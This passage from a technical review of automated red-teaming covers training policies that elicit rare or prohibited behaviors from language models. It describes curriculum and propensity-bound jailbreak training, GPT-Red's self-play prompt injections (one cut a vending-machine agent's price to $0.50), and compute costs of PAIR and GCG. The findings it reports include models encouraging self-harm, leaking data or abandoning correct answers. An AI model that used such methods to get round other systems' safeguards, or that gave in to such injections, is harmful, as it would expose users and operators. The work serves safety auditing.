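If the proposal never produces some of the target's successful responses, the right-hand side is too low, which does no harm to a lower bound. The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log Z(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\lambda s(x,y)+\log p_m(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big]$$

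The expression in brackets is the reward for a prompt x and one response y from the proposal. It rises when y fits the rubric better or when the target becomes more likely to give y, even if that probability only goes from one in a billion to one in a hundred million.

Take one objection and suppose the target has three possible replies:

| Reply | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Reward |
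|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the correct answer | 99.99% | 0% | none, since it never comes up |
| Gives in briefly | 0.008% | 50% | −8.7 |
| Gives in with a long apology | 0.002% | 50% | −10.1 |

Both ways of giving in are complete successes, so s = 0 and the reward for the brief one is log(0.00008/0.5) = −8.7. The average reward is −9.43, which corresponds to a probability of 0.008%. The true probability is 0.01%, or −9.21 on the log scale.

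Suppose a better objection makes both ways of giving in three times as likely. Every reward then rises by log 3, or about 1.1. The rewards for the two replies differ by 1.4, so one sample per objection could still make the worse objection look better, but a few dozen samples would be enough to show which is better. If the auditor sampled the target directly, 10,000 tries with each objection would give about one success for the original and three for the better one, which is too few to tell them apart with any confidence.

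The second formula would give Z(x) itself rather than a bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses that kind of reweighting to measure small probabilities. When the formula is used as a training reward, however, a few samples can dominate the average, because the weights for long responses can differ by many orders of magnitude. Taking logarithms first keeps the reward steady but gives only a bound.

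### When the bound is loose

The difference between the two sides of the inequality has an exact form:

$$\log Z(x)-\text{bound}=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p^{*}(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad p^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{p_m(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda s(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

With a yes-or-no judge, p* is effectively the target's own distribution over responses that show the behavior. In the example, the target's brief concessions are four times as common as its long apologies. A proposal with the same proportions, 80% and 20%, would make the bound exact, and every sample would score −9.21.

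The bound is loose when the proposal shows the behavior in a style the target rarely uses. Suppose 10% of the proposal's replies are gushing apologies that the target would give once in a trillion tries, and the rest keep the 80–20 proportions. The bound drops to −10.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.002%, about a fifth of the true value. Small differences in style also add up over a long response. If the target's log-probability for each token is 0.1 nats lower than the proposal's on average, the difference over a 500-token response is 50 nats.

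A proposal that often fails gives a worse bound. If it keeps the correct answer in 10% of its replies, each of those replies earns about −108, and the bound falls to −19, a probability of about six in a billion, which is useless as an estimate of how often the target gives in.

A loose bound doesn't harm training if it is equally loose for every prompt, because GRPO compares prompts only with others in the same group. If the looseness varies, the policy can raise its reward by finding prompts on which the proposal and the target happen to agree. In the extreme case, both respond harmlessly, so the correction is about zero and the reward is −100λ. A prompt that makes the proposal show the behavior perfectly earns a lower reward than this if the correction subtracts more than 100λ nats. λ therefore determines which prompts training favors, as well as the scale of the reward.

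Transluce later added a second estimate for the point in training when the policy starts to succeed. The auditor draws one response y_q from the proposal and one response y_p from the target itself, which needs no correction, and uses the larger reward:

$$\max\big\{\lambda s(x,y_q)+\log p_m(y_q\mid x)-\log q(y_q\mid x),\ \ \lambda s(x,y_p)\big\}-\log 2$$

This is still a lower bound on average. Before taking logarithms, both estimates have the right mean, except that the proposal's may be too low. The mean of half their sum is therefore never too high, and half the larger estimate is never more than half the sum. Log 2 is subtracted because the larger estimate is halved. Early in training, the signal comes from the proposal's response, and as the prompts improve, it comes from the target's own responses instead.

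### What Transluce found with it

Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies that write realistic, ordinary-language prompts, guided by the propensity bound. The policies found previously unknown behaviors, including models encouraging self-harm in response to innocent-looking prompts. Transluce's summary lists Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as targets, all of which have public weights.

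Findings of this kind show that a behavior can occur, but not how often users would encounter it, since a trained policy deliberately looks for unusual prompts. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), later work from the same lab, separates these two questions. It catalogs over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models, such as making up a name for the user or answering an English question in Russian, and estimates the rate of each by sampling many more responses after the pattern is found. Some behaviors appeared in 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them. A behavior can therefore be common in responses to the right prompt yet almost never appear in ordinary testing, because such prompts are rare.

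Chowdhury and colleagues searched for prompts with a white-box method that evolves prompts toward a behavior and a black-box method that generates and tests prompts in bulk. Both methods tended to exploit gaps in the rubric, especially for behaviors that were hard to elicit. For example, their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as an instance of the behavior. They fixed such gaps over several rounds in which people labeled the search results and a language model revised the rubric to match the labels. An auditor who uses a dense reward should expect the same problem, because a policy that can't yet produce the real behavior may still find a response that the judge wrongly counts as that behavior.

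### A curriculum of targets

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, October 2026) changes the target and keeps the reward the same. The policy trains first against a modified version of the target that shows the behavior readily, then against a series of versions progressively closer to the original.

By default, there are six versions of the target. The first carries the whole modification to the weights, the next four carry 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of it, and the last is the original target. At each step, the policy writes 64 prompts for a behavior, the current version answers each one, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 100. When a group's mean score reaches 60, training moves on to the next version.

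Some made-up numbers show why this can help. Suppose each move to the next version divides a given policy's success rate by six. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time on the first version would succeed about once in 13,000 tries on the original, far too rarely to learn from. On the second version it would still succeed 10% of the time, and 99.9% of groups would contain a success. Training on that version can then raise the success rate again before the policy moves to the next one.

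The researchers tested several settings on one prohibited request, with three training runs each. With three versions, all three runs reached the original target and then failed, probably because the last jump was too large. Eleven versions did about as well as six. When training moved on at a mean score of 20, one of the three runs failed. Thresholds from 40 to 90 all worked, though 90 took nearly twice as many steps as 60. Removing the penalty for drift left the scores about the same, but the prompts in two of the three runs lost nearly all their variety.

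The main tests cover prohibited requests on two open models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The policy starts as Qwen3.5 9B. One judge scores the target's response and gives partial credit in six steps, but a try counts as a success only with the full 100 points. A second judge checks the prompt and sets the reward to zero if it contains part of the answer or asks for fiction, which rules out trivial solutions that elicitation policies often find. Each trained policy then gets 256 tries per request against the original target, and the results are averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

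### One policy per behavior

Burzyński and colleagues first trained a separate policy for each request. They compared the curriculum with the propensity bound and with direct training, which used reinforcement learning against the original target throughout. For each model, they chose four requests that the modified version fulfilled readily but that a policy without reinforcement learning had failed to elicit in about 5,100 tries. That puts the policy's success rate below about 0.06% with 95% confidence, so at most 4% of groups would have contained a full success at the start.

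| Target | Curriculum | Propensity bound | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4% to 50% | 0% to 10% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 0.3% to 34% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% to 61% | 0% to 0.1% | 0% to 16% |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest pass@1 among the four requests. The curriculum had the best average in all twelve settings. In three of them, all with Gemma, its rate was below 1%, and some runs found nothing.

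The selection of requests made direct training likely to fail, because direct training started from the same policy that produced no success in those 5,100 tries. An appendix gives results without this selection, using the four requests chosen for Gemma on gpt-oss-120b, which is easier to elicit them from. Direct training scored 86% to 91% on three of the four, slightly ahead of the curriculum's 81% to 88%, but scored zero on the fourth, where the curriculum reached 71%. So when the reward isn't sparse, a curriculum adds little beyond some protection against a run that never starts learning.

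Policies trained on the bound learned to get an answer out of the target, but seldom a complete one, so their results depend a good deal on the strict definition of success. On the gpt-oss-120b requests in the table, they almost never earned full marks. But on three of the four requests, they got a relevant response that met at least one of the judge's six content criteria 86% to 98% of the time, more often than the curriculum's policies did. With a threshold of three criteria, the curriculum's policies did better on all four.

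### One policy for eight behaviors

The order changed when a single policy was trained on several requests together. The researchers took 47 prohibited requests from Transluce's work, picked 8 at random for training and held out the other 39. In the curriculum runs, each request moved through the series of versions separately, so an easy one could advance while a hard one stayed behind. The table gives the average pass@1 on the held-out requests.

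| Target | Curriculum | Propensity bound | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.2% | 60.0% | 7.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.3% | 62.8% | 56.4% |

The bound also did best on the eight training requests for both targets. On Gemma, two of the three direct runs scored near zero, so the 7.0% average comes almost entirely from the third, which must have reached about 21%. On gpt-oss-120b, direct training scored about as well as the curriculum, since a two-point difference means little with three runs each.

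The tables for one request and for eight also use requests selected in different ways. The requests for the separate policies were chosen because they were hard, while the 39 held-out requests were left over from a random draw, and many of them are easy on gpt-oss-120b even before reinforcement learning. The rise from near zero to 60% therefore can't be due entirely to joint training. The reversal between the curriculum and the bound is stronger evidence, because all three methods in each table used the same requests.

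### Do easier behaviors form a curriculum?

Transluce proposed the idea of a natural curriculum, in which success on easy behaviors helps with hard ones. This would explain why joint training can help even when the target is unchanged.

This is plausible because all the behaviors train the same weights. If one behavior succeeds in 5% of tries, 96% of its groups contain a success, compared with 0.6% for a behavior that succeeds once in 10,000 tries. A way of asking that works for the first behavior then becomes more likely to be used for the others too.

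Burzyński and colleagues consider their results for direct training on gpt-oss-120b consistent with this idea. It mostly failed on the hard requests one at a time but did well on the mixed set. The failures on Gemma also fit if Gemma's set had fewer easy requests. But the same pattern would appear if direct training had learned the easy requests and made no progress on the hard ones. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train one policy on a single hard request and another on that request alongside easier ones, compare them on the hard request, then repeat the test with companions that are all equally hard.

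The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the bound in particular needed to be trained on other requests at the same time. Its reward is supposed to be dense for every request, so it should depend less on the presence of easy requests than direct training does. This surprised the researchers too, and they looked for a cause on one request where the bound had failed in all three runs and the curriculum had succeeded in all three.

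The policy itself often declined to write a prompt for a prohibited request. In 40 of the 48 single-request runs with the bound, it was still declining at the end of training, and none of those 40 produced a full success. In joint training, it soon stopped declining in every run. Three single-request runs therefore started from a policy that had already learned to accept the task. The refusals disappeared, but only one of the three runs scored above zero, at 7.8%. Declining also had not always kept the target from answering. In the original runs on this request, the policies declined in at least 98% of their outputs, but 18% of tries still drew a response that met one or more of the criteria.

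Joint training with the bound used 256 tries per step, while single-request training used 64, so the researchers also raised the single-request groups to 256. All three runs scored zero, and the policies kept refusing. Two of these runs lasted 100 steps and one lasted 200, compared with 400 before. The longest used as many tries as a joint run on the same target, but all on one request. This suggests that the joint runs benefited from the mix of requests and not just from more tries, though a single run is weak evidence. The researchers didn't try combining the larger groups with the prepared policy.

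The settings of the bound are another possible cause. The researchers chose them by testing 17 combinations, once each, on a single request against Gemma. When the reward was the larger of two rewards, pass@1 was 19.9% with λ = 1.1, 0.8% with λ = 1.3, and zero with λ = 0.9, 1.5, 1.7 or 2.5. It was also zero for all eleven combinations that used another form of the reward. A method that works in such a narrow range on one request may well need different settings on the next, though with only one run per setting, some of the pattern could be luck.

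Burzyński and colleagues also counted every token in the bound's likelihood correction, while Transluce counted at most 64. If each token's log-probability were 0.2 nats lower under the target than under the proposal, a 600-token response would lose 120 nats, which is more than the 110 that a perfect score can add when λ is 1.1. With the 64-token cap, it would lose about 13. Complete answers tend to be long, so counting every token might explain why policies trained on the bound so often stopped at partial ones. No experiment has tested this, and it can't be the full explanation, because the joint runs used the same correction and succeeded.

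The researchers list other limits. They used one starting model for the policy and a small set of prohibited requests, and costs kept the number of runs low. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the two targets, and other models judged that target's responses more strictly.

### What the auditor needs from the target

The curriculum requires white-box access because the auditor must modify the target's weights to build the easier versions. After that, she needs only the text those versions generate. The bound requires the probability of a given response under both the target and the proposal. In Burzyński and colleagues' experiments, the proposal was the same modified version that began the curriculum, so both methods needed the weights. But the bound doesn't require modified weights. Transluce's later work on prohibited requests used a proposal that left the weights unchanged,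 and a proposal made with a system prompt would need only the target's token probabilities, so grey-box access would be enough.

Neither method works on a commercial model that returns only text. The remaining options are direct training, which Transluce has also tried with black-box access, or training against an open model instead.

She may need a separate modification or system prompt for each of her 40 descriptions, and making them would offset some of the saving from training a single policy. The experiments needed only one modified version per target because all the prohibited requests have the same obstacle, the target's refusal. A version that gives in to wrongful objections doesn't help with a behavior such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Burzyński and colleagues expect that a curriculum could work for other rare behaviors if someone can build the easier versions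 and a judge that recognizes the behavior, but they tested only refusals.

Both methods also assume that the target can show the behavior at all. The researchers dropped one of Transluce's 48 requests because even the modified Gemma gave no high-scoring response to it. With no successes, a curriculum never gets past its first stage, and the proposal contributes nothing useful to the bound.

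## Testing the policy on unseen behaviors and unseen targets

Suppose the auditor trains a policy on 20 of her 40 descriptions. It saves her work only if it also succeeds on the other 20. If she had to train it against an open model because the closed one returns only text, it must also succeed on the closed model, which it has never queried. She can't tell from its training scores whether it will do either. The policy may have learned a template that fits only the 20 training behaviors, or learned to exploit a weakness that only the open model has.

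### How far a behavior is from the training set

A held-out behavior can be nearly the same as one in the training set or have almost nothing in common with it. The auditor can separate four distances:

| Distance | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| New case | The target gives up a correct answer about tennis | The target gives up a correct answer about geography |
| Reworded description | "The model gives up a correct answer when the user objects" | "The assistant withdraws a true statement under pressure" |
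| New behavior, same domain | Giving up correct answers | Praising a weak poem because the user wrote it |
| New domain | Behaviors that please the user | Adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong |

A policy that handles new cases but fails on a reworded description has learned prompts that depend on the description's exact wording. If it also handles new behaviors in the same domain, it may have learned a general way to exploit the target's tendency to agree with users. Success in a new domain is better evidence that the policy can turn a description into a suitable prompt, because a method for getting the target to agree with users would not make it, for example, add chocolate to a recipe.

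How she splits her data determines how far from the training data she tests the policy. If she pools all her test cases and sets aside a random tenth, nearly every behavior in the test also appears in training, so she mostly tests new cases of behaviors the policy was trained on. She has to hold out whole behavior descriptions, with all their cases, to test new behaviors, and every description in a domain to test a new domain. Li and colleagues generated their training examples from the test items, so their near-perfect jailbreak rates only show how well the policy does on cases close to its training data.

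She also needs the success rate of the same model before reinforcement learning, because some held-out behaviors are easy to elicit without it. Let u be the untrained model's success rate and t the trained policy's, with "old" for the training behaviors and "new" for the held-out ones. The share of the improvement that carries over is

$$R=\frac{t_{\text{new}}-u_{\text{new}}}{t_{\text{old}}-u_{\text{old}}}$$

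Suppose training raises success from 20% to 60% on the training behaviors and from 50% to 60% on the held-out ones. R is then only 25%, even though the trained policy's equal success on both sets looks like complete generalization.

Many cases of a few behaviors give less evidence than the number of tries suggests, because cases of the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together. With n tries in total, m cases per behavior and a correlation ρ between cases of the same behavior, the tries are worth about

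$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, 800 tries on 8 behaviors are worth about 26, while 800 tries on 40 behaviors are worth about 119.

### Published tests on new behaviors

Most published tests hold out behaviors within one domain. Beutel and colleagues held out 1,102 goals, all of them prompt injections, and the 39 held-out requests in the curriculum study were all prohibited.

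*RedTWIZ* uses a trained policy to steer its attacks and tests it on cybersecurity goals that did not appear in training. Compared with the same system without steering, success rose from 76.25% to 77.25% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 51% to 57.25% on Claude 3 Haiku, from 30.5% to 33.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 66.25% to 70.25% on Amazon Nova Pro. The gains are consistent but small. The rates are all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which would be consistent with 400 attempts per target, and with that many attempts even the largest gain could be due to chance.

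In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. They trained on one set of goals and held out another, chosen to include goals that datasets on harmful content rarely cover.

For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric. The researchers combined the examples and disguises into 36,220 training instructions for a policy based on Qwen3 8B, and a judge scored the target's responses against the rubric. On the held-out goals, they counted successes with garak's detectors, which were not used in training. Learning to exploit the judge's mistakes would therefore have done little to raise the policy's success count.

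The trained policies did better than the untrained Qwen3 8B on both sets of goals, and the comparison was fair because the untrained model received the same detailed instructions. But the large model also wrote the examples and disguises for the held-out goals, so the policy never had to work from a bare description. The test included 29,400 instructions for these goals, but the strength of the evidence for new behaviors depends more on the number of separate goals.

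Some of the gain on new goals may also have little to do with elicitation. The reward was lowest for output with no readable prompt, slightly higher for a well-formed prompt that failed, and high for success. The starting model had safety training, so it may at first have declined some tasks, as the policies in the curriculum study did. A policy that learns to accept the task and use the right format will improve on every goal, including ones far from its training set. The auditor can check for this by counting malformed and declined outputs separately, before and after training.

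None of these studies tests the effect of changing only the wording of a description, although this would be easy. The auditor could write five paraphrases of each held-out description and see whether success varies more between paraphrases than between repeated runs on the same paraphrase. The studies also don't train a policy on prohibited requests and then test it on an ordinary fault such as wrongful deference.

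### From one target to others

New targets also differ in how similar they are to the one used in training. A larger model from the same family usually shares much of its training data and methods with the smaller one, while another developer's model shares less. A later version of the same model may be similar in most respects, but its developer may have trained it to resist the prompts that worked before.

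Li and colleagues tested the first two of these. They took prompts from a policy that they had trained with DPO against Llama 3.1 8B and tried them on other models:

| Target | Exact harmful strings | Harmful behaviors | Harmful behaviors, no WildChat data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
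| GPT-4o, prompt in the user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

Behaviors transferred almost completely to the larger Llama, but exact strings transferred less well, probably because one different word counts as a failure. The 70B model is also a later release than the 8B one, so this comparison changes both size and version. The success rate for behaviors fell to between 16% and 28% on the closed models, all from 2024.

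The rates count the best of 25 prompts per item. This could mean that at least one of the 25 worked on the new target, or that the researchers tried only the prompt that had scored best on the 8B model. The second test would be much harder, so the rates are difficult to compare with those of other studies without knowing which one was used.

### Where the transferable skill came from

The last column of the table comes from an experiment that varied the fine-tuning data. The main policy was first fine-tuned on real user messages from WildChat, some of which may be attempts to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. The comparison policy started with the machine-written UltraChat data instead, then had the same kind of preference training.

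The change made no difference on the training target, but the policy's successes on the 50 test behaviors fell from 14 to zero on GPT-4o with the prompt in the system message, and from 13 to zero on Claude. The other two drops, from 49 to 44 on the larger Llama and from 8 to 4 on GPT-4o with the prompt in the user message, are small enough to be chance. Zero successes in 50 is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

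The most likely explanation is that the policy learned its more widely effective strategies from WildChat users, who were trying to get past a commercial model's safeguards. Some of their methods also worked on other commercial models. Preference training against one small Llama model rewards any strategy that works on that model, whether or not it works on others.

But the two datasets also differ in other ways. The WildChat prompts were 128 to 1,024 characters long, while the UltraChat prompts were each under 100 tokens and nearly ten times as numerous. Length, style or variety could account for part of the difference in results. Removing only the attacks from WildChat would be a cleaner test.

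For the auditor's own behaviors, the result suggests looking for human-written examples before training. The WildChat data may not help much with the wrongful objection, because the first message of a conversation is rarely an objection to an earlier answer.

### Pooling rewards over several targets

An auditor can also make transfer part of the training objective. With M targets, the pooled reward for a prompt is the average of its expected scores:

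$$\bar J_r(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}J_{r,m}(x)$$

Suppose a researcher trains the policy against three models. One objection makes the first model give in 90% of the time but never works on the other two, while another works 40% of the time on each. Training on the first model alone favors the first objection, but pooling the reward across all three favors the second, which averages 40% against the first's 30%. The second is also more likely to work on a fourth model. However, pooling requires at least three queries per prompt instead of one.

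In September 2025, Transluce used pooled rewards to study closed frontier models, training small policies jointly on 48 prohibited requests. The white-box variant trained against open models with the propensity bound, and the black-box variant used only a judge's scores of the target's responses. Transluce reported high success rates on several leading closed models of the time.

The policies had trained on all 48 requests, so those rates are weak evidence about new behaviors. Only the variant trained on an open model tests whether prompts transfer to a closed one. The other variant trains on the closed model's own responses, so its success on that model shows only that black-box training can work. Even so, the results show that a small policy can elicit prohibited responses from a much larger and more capable target.

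### Self-play at scale

OpenAI has trained a policy on a far larger scale, with targets that change during training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. The policy receives a goal and a place where it may write, such as one search result the target is about to read. Most of its goals are prompt injections.

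The training method is self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, learn at the same time. Each round has these steps:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a goal and the place where the attacker may write.
2. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft as often as it likes within its limits.
3. It submits one final version. The earlier trials don't count toward the reward.
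4. Automatic checks give zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.
5. The defender carries on with its task from that point. The attacker earns reward if the defender does what the goal describes, and the defender earns reward for resisting and finishing its task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The goals include leaking private data, running untrusted code and breaking a rule in the system message. Some of the rules are harmless, such as including the word "infinity" in every reply. The training also includes requests that the defender should refuse, scored by how close the response comes to a maximally harmful one. Wallace and colleagues say the policy was trained less on these requests, attacks that use images and attacks that take several turns.

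GPT-Red is an elicitation policy because it takes the goal as input, but it also searches each time it runs, so its prompts depend on the target. In an early experiment, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and then replayed the attacks found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which indicates that the attacker had adapted them to each model. Training against a single defender often led to mode collapse. Pooling rewards across targets pushes a policy toward prompts that work on many models if it never sees the target's replies, but a policy that can read them can learn to look for each model's particular weakness.

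Self-play also seems to help with unseen targets. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker did well against that defender but worse against held-out ones, and was more likely to collapse. They give no figures for this comparison. In a separate self-play run, they saved versions of both models during training and found that later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved defender, so adapting to new defenders had not generally made the attacker worse against old ones.

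### GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings

The main outside comparison uses a 2025 challenge in which people wrote prompt injections. OpenAI built an internal copy with GPT-5.1 as the target and with scenarios and goals that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-Red* (2026).

Part of that gap probably comes from testing drafts on the target many times. When prompted to write a single attack, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans, and it did much better once it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of test queries, so its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red was trained against a set of earlier models up to GPT-5.5, which may have included GPT-5.1, so the test is better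 evidence about new scenarios than about a new target.

A smaller test changed the surrounding system as well. GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent, built on GPT-5.4 mini, leak data in ten held-out scenarios. Each attacker had three runs and could work on the scenarios in any order, using lessons from one in the next. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This fits the earlier results for rubrics, where training added little when an untrained model could already elicit the behavior.

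GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the system and practiced on a simulation first. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Prompts found in a close simulation can therefore work on the live system, though this is a single case.

Wallace and colleagues also compared repeated sampling with search, using a prompted attacker that had no special training. For the same number of queries, an attacker that saw the results of its earlier tries succeeded more often than one making independent tries, and its lead grew with the number of queries. They don't compare GPT-Red with other published trained policies. They also don't show whether it succeeds on another developer's models, since all the targets they identify are OpenAI's own, except the vending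 machine, whose underlying model they don't name.

### A later version that has seen the attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train earlier models, so GPT-5.6 is an unusual test of transfer to a later version. When GPT-Red ran again on the challenge scenarios and could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, it succeeded in less than 4% of tries. For direct prompt injections, where the attack is in a message to the model, OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.05%.

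These low rates could mean that GPT-5.6 has become hard to manipulate in general, or that it has learned to resist the kinds of attack this policy writes. Some other tests support the first explanation. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 challenge, apart from one apparent failure that was a grading error. Wallace and colleagues had also held out the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks from its training, along with whole datasets and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these held-out sets. It therefore failed much more often on attacks chosen for their strength than on fresh ones, although grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of the tests.

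The auditor faces the same problem if a developer trains the next version of a model on her reports. Suppose her policy made the old version abandon a correct answer 40% of the time but makes the new version do so 2% of the time. She should try objections from a different source, such as people or a separately trained policy, before she concludes that the behavior has become rare.

### Replaying prompts, rerunning the policy and training it further

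An auditor with a new target can replay the prompts that worked on the old one, run the policy again to write new prompts, or train the policy further on the new target.

A policy such as Li and colleagues' π(x|r) receives only the desired response or behavior, so it draws prompts from the same distribution for every target. A policy such as GPT-Red also receives the target's replies, so it can adapt its prompts to each target.

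For a policy without that feedback, replaying saved prompts can work better than rerunning the policy. Suppose 10% of its prompts work on the old target and 10% on the new one, but a prompt that worked on the old target has a 40% chance of working on the new one. If results are independent, five saved prompts give a 92% chance of at least one success, compared with 41% for five fresh ones. The advantage disappears if success on the old target doesn't help predict success on the new one. It also shrinks if the saved prompts are near-copies, since these would tend to succeed or fail together.

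How well attacks transfer also depends on the age gap between models. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on held-out versions of GPT, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. An auditor who replays prompts on an older model can therefore overestimate how well they will work on the next one.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests a trained policy on a different target model without further training. The policy is a bandit, a simple learning method that chooses among options based on their past rewards. The researchers trained bandits on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 70B for 10,000 tries, then ran each one on the other model for 5,000 tries. A cautious version trained on Llama succeeded in 31.2% of its tries on Mistral, compared with 36.3% when trained and tested on the same model. For a more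 aggressive version, the two rates were 55.5% and 56.7%.

The paper describes these results as keeping 86% and 98% of the original success. Both figures include successes that random choice would have achieved anyway. The bandits did better than random choice on the new target. But if, for example, random choice had succeeded 25% of the time there, the cautious bandit would have kept only 55% of its improvement over random choice.

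Further training can adapt the policy itself, at the risk of tying it to the new target. *Red-TTT* (2026) trains its attacker during the attack on one target, then tests whether the resulting prompts work on another. The control draws best-of-N samples from an attacker that receives no further training. The table gives the number of behaviors, out of 200, that each method's final prompts elicited when replayed:

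| Attacked first | Prompts replayed on | Best-of-N | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 51 |
| Llama 3 8B | gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 15 |

Further training didn't make the prompts less transferable overall, but it added only 9 and 13 behaviors in the first two rows and none in the third. The counts cover all 200 behaviors, so a method that succeeds on more of them with the first target has more working prompts to carry over, even if each prompt transfers no better.

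Two cases from *Red-TTT* suggest that further training helps partly by teaching the attacker to accept the task. Both involved GPT-4.1 mini and behaviors for which the control failed in all 120 tries. In both, the attacker at first refused to write a prompt. Its learned willingness to do so should carry over to any target.

These results don't show which of the three options works best. The bandit experiment reruns a policy on a new target, while the *Red-TTT* experiment replays prompts after further training on another target. A direct comparison would apply all three options to the same new target and behaviors, and include the queries used for further training in the total.

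## Comparing methods at equal budget

To choose a method for her 40 descriptions, the auditor needs to compare the methods' success rates at equal effort. Published rates seldom allow this comparison. For example, the 25 tries per item that Li and colleagues report exclude all the queries used to train their policy.

### Five units of effort

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
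| Target queries | Calls to the target model | The work of writing prompts and judging responses |
| Attacker tokens | Text that the prompt-writing model reads and writes | The target, the judge and any gradients |
| FLOPs (floating-point operations) | Arithmetic in every model involved | Prices, waiting time and human labor |
| Dollars | Fees and rented hardware | Equipment and staff she already has |
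| Elapsed time | Hours from start to result | How many machines ran at once |

The choice of budget unit can determine which method looks better. Suppose two methods both elicit a behavior. The first sends 1,000 independent prompts of 50 tokens each. The second refines one prompt over 100 tries, and its attacker model reads and writes 2,000 tokens per try. Attacker tokens cost $20 per million.

| | 1,000 independent tries | 100 refined tries |
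|---|---|---|
| Target queries | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attacker tokens | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost at $0.002 per target response | $3.00 | $4.20 |
| Cost at $0.01 per target response | $11.00 | $5.00 |
| Steps that must wait for the one before | None | 99 |

Refinement uses a tenth as many queries as independent sampling, so an auditor with a daily query limit would prefer it. Sampling costs less when target responses are cheap, and it can finish in minutes if the provider accepts many requests at once. An auditor who runs a small target on her own machine would probably prefer sampling.

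### Charging attacks for compute

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared three jailbreak methods by FLOPs. One applies a randomly chosen template to the request, which makes it a form of repeated sampling. The others are PAIR, the refinement loop, and GCG, the gradient search. A forward pass through a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations, so the costs per step are

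$$c_{\text{template}}=2N_ML_{\text{gen}}+2N_JL_J$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}}=c_{\text{template}}+2N_AL_A$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}}=c_{\text{template}}+131\cdot 2N_ML_{\text{opt}}$$

M is the target, J the judge and A the attacker model. L_gen is the length of the response, L_J and L_A are the lengths of text that the judge and attacker process, and L_opt is the length of the prompt being optimized. The 131 is 128 candidate prompts plus an allowance of three passes for the gradient.

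If the target and judge each have 8 billion parameters and text lengths are typical of the paper, the target's response takes about 4 trillion operations. The judge's verdict takes about 32 trillion because the judge reads about 2,000 tokens. The extra passes in a GCG step take about 210 trillion. The template try and the GCG step would still count as equal if the budget were measured in target queries.

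The published totals don't fit these formulas well. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the table lists 9.2 trillion operations for templates to reach 50% success, which is less than the formula gives for a single judged try. The figures are therefore better evidence of rough proportions than of actual amounts.

Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed each method ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. On three of the nine models that they tested with both methods, PAIR had the higher success rate after ten steps:

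| Target | PAIR, success in ten steps | Templates, success in ten steps | PAIR, trillion operations to 50% | Templates, trillion operations to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO version) | 75% | 67% | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 94% | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98% | 86% | 31.3 | 21.2 |

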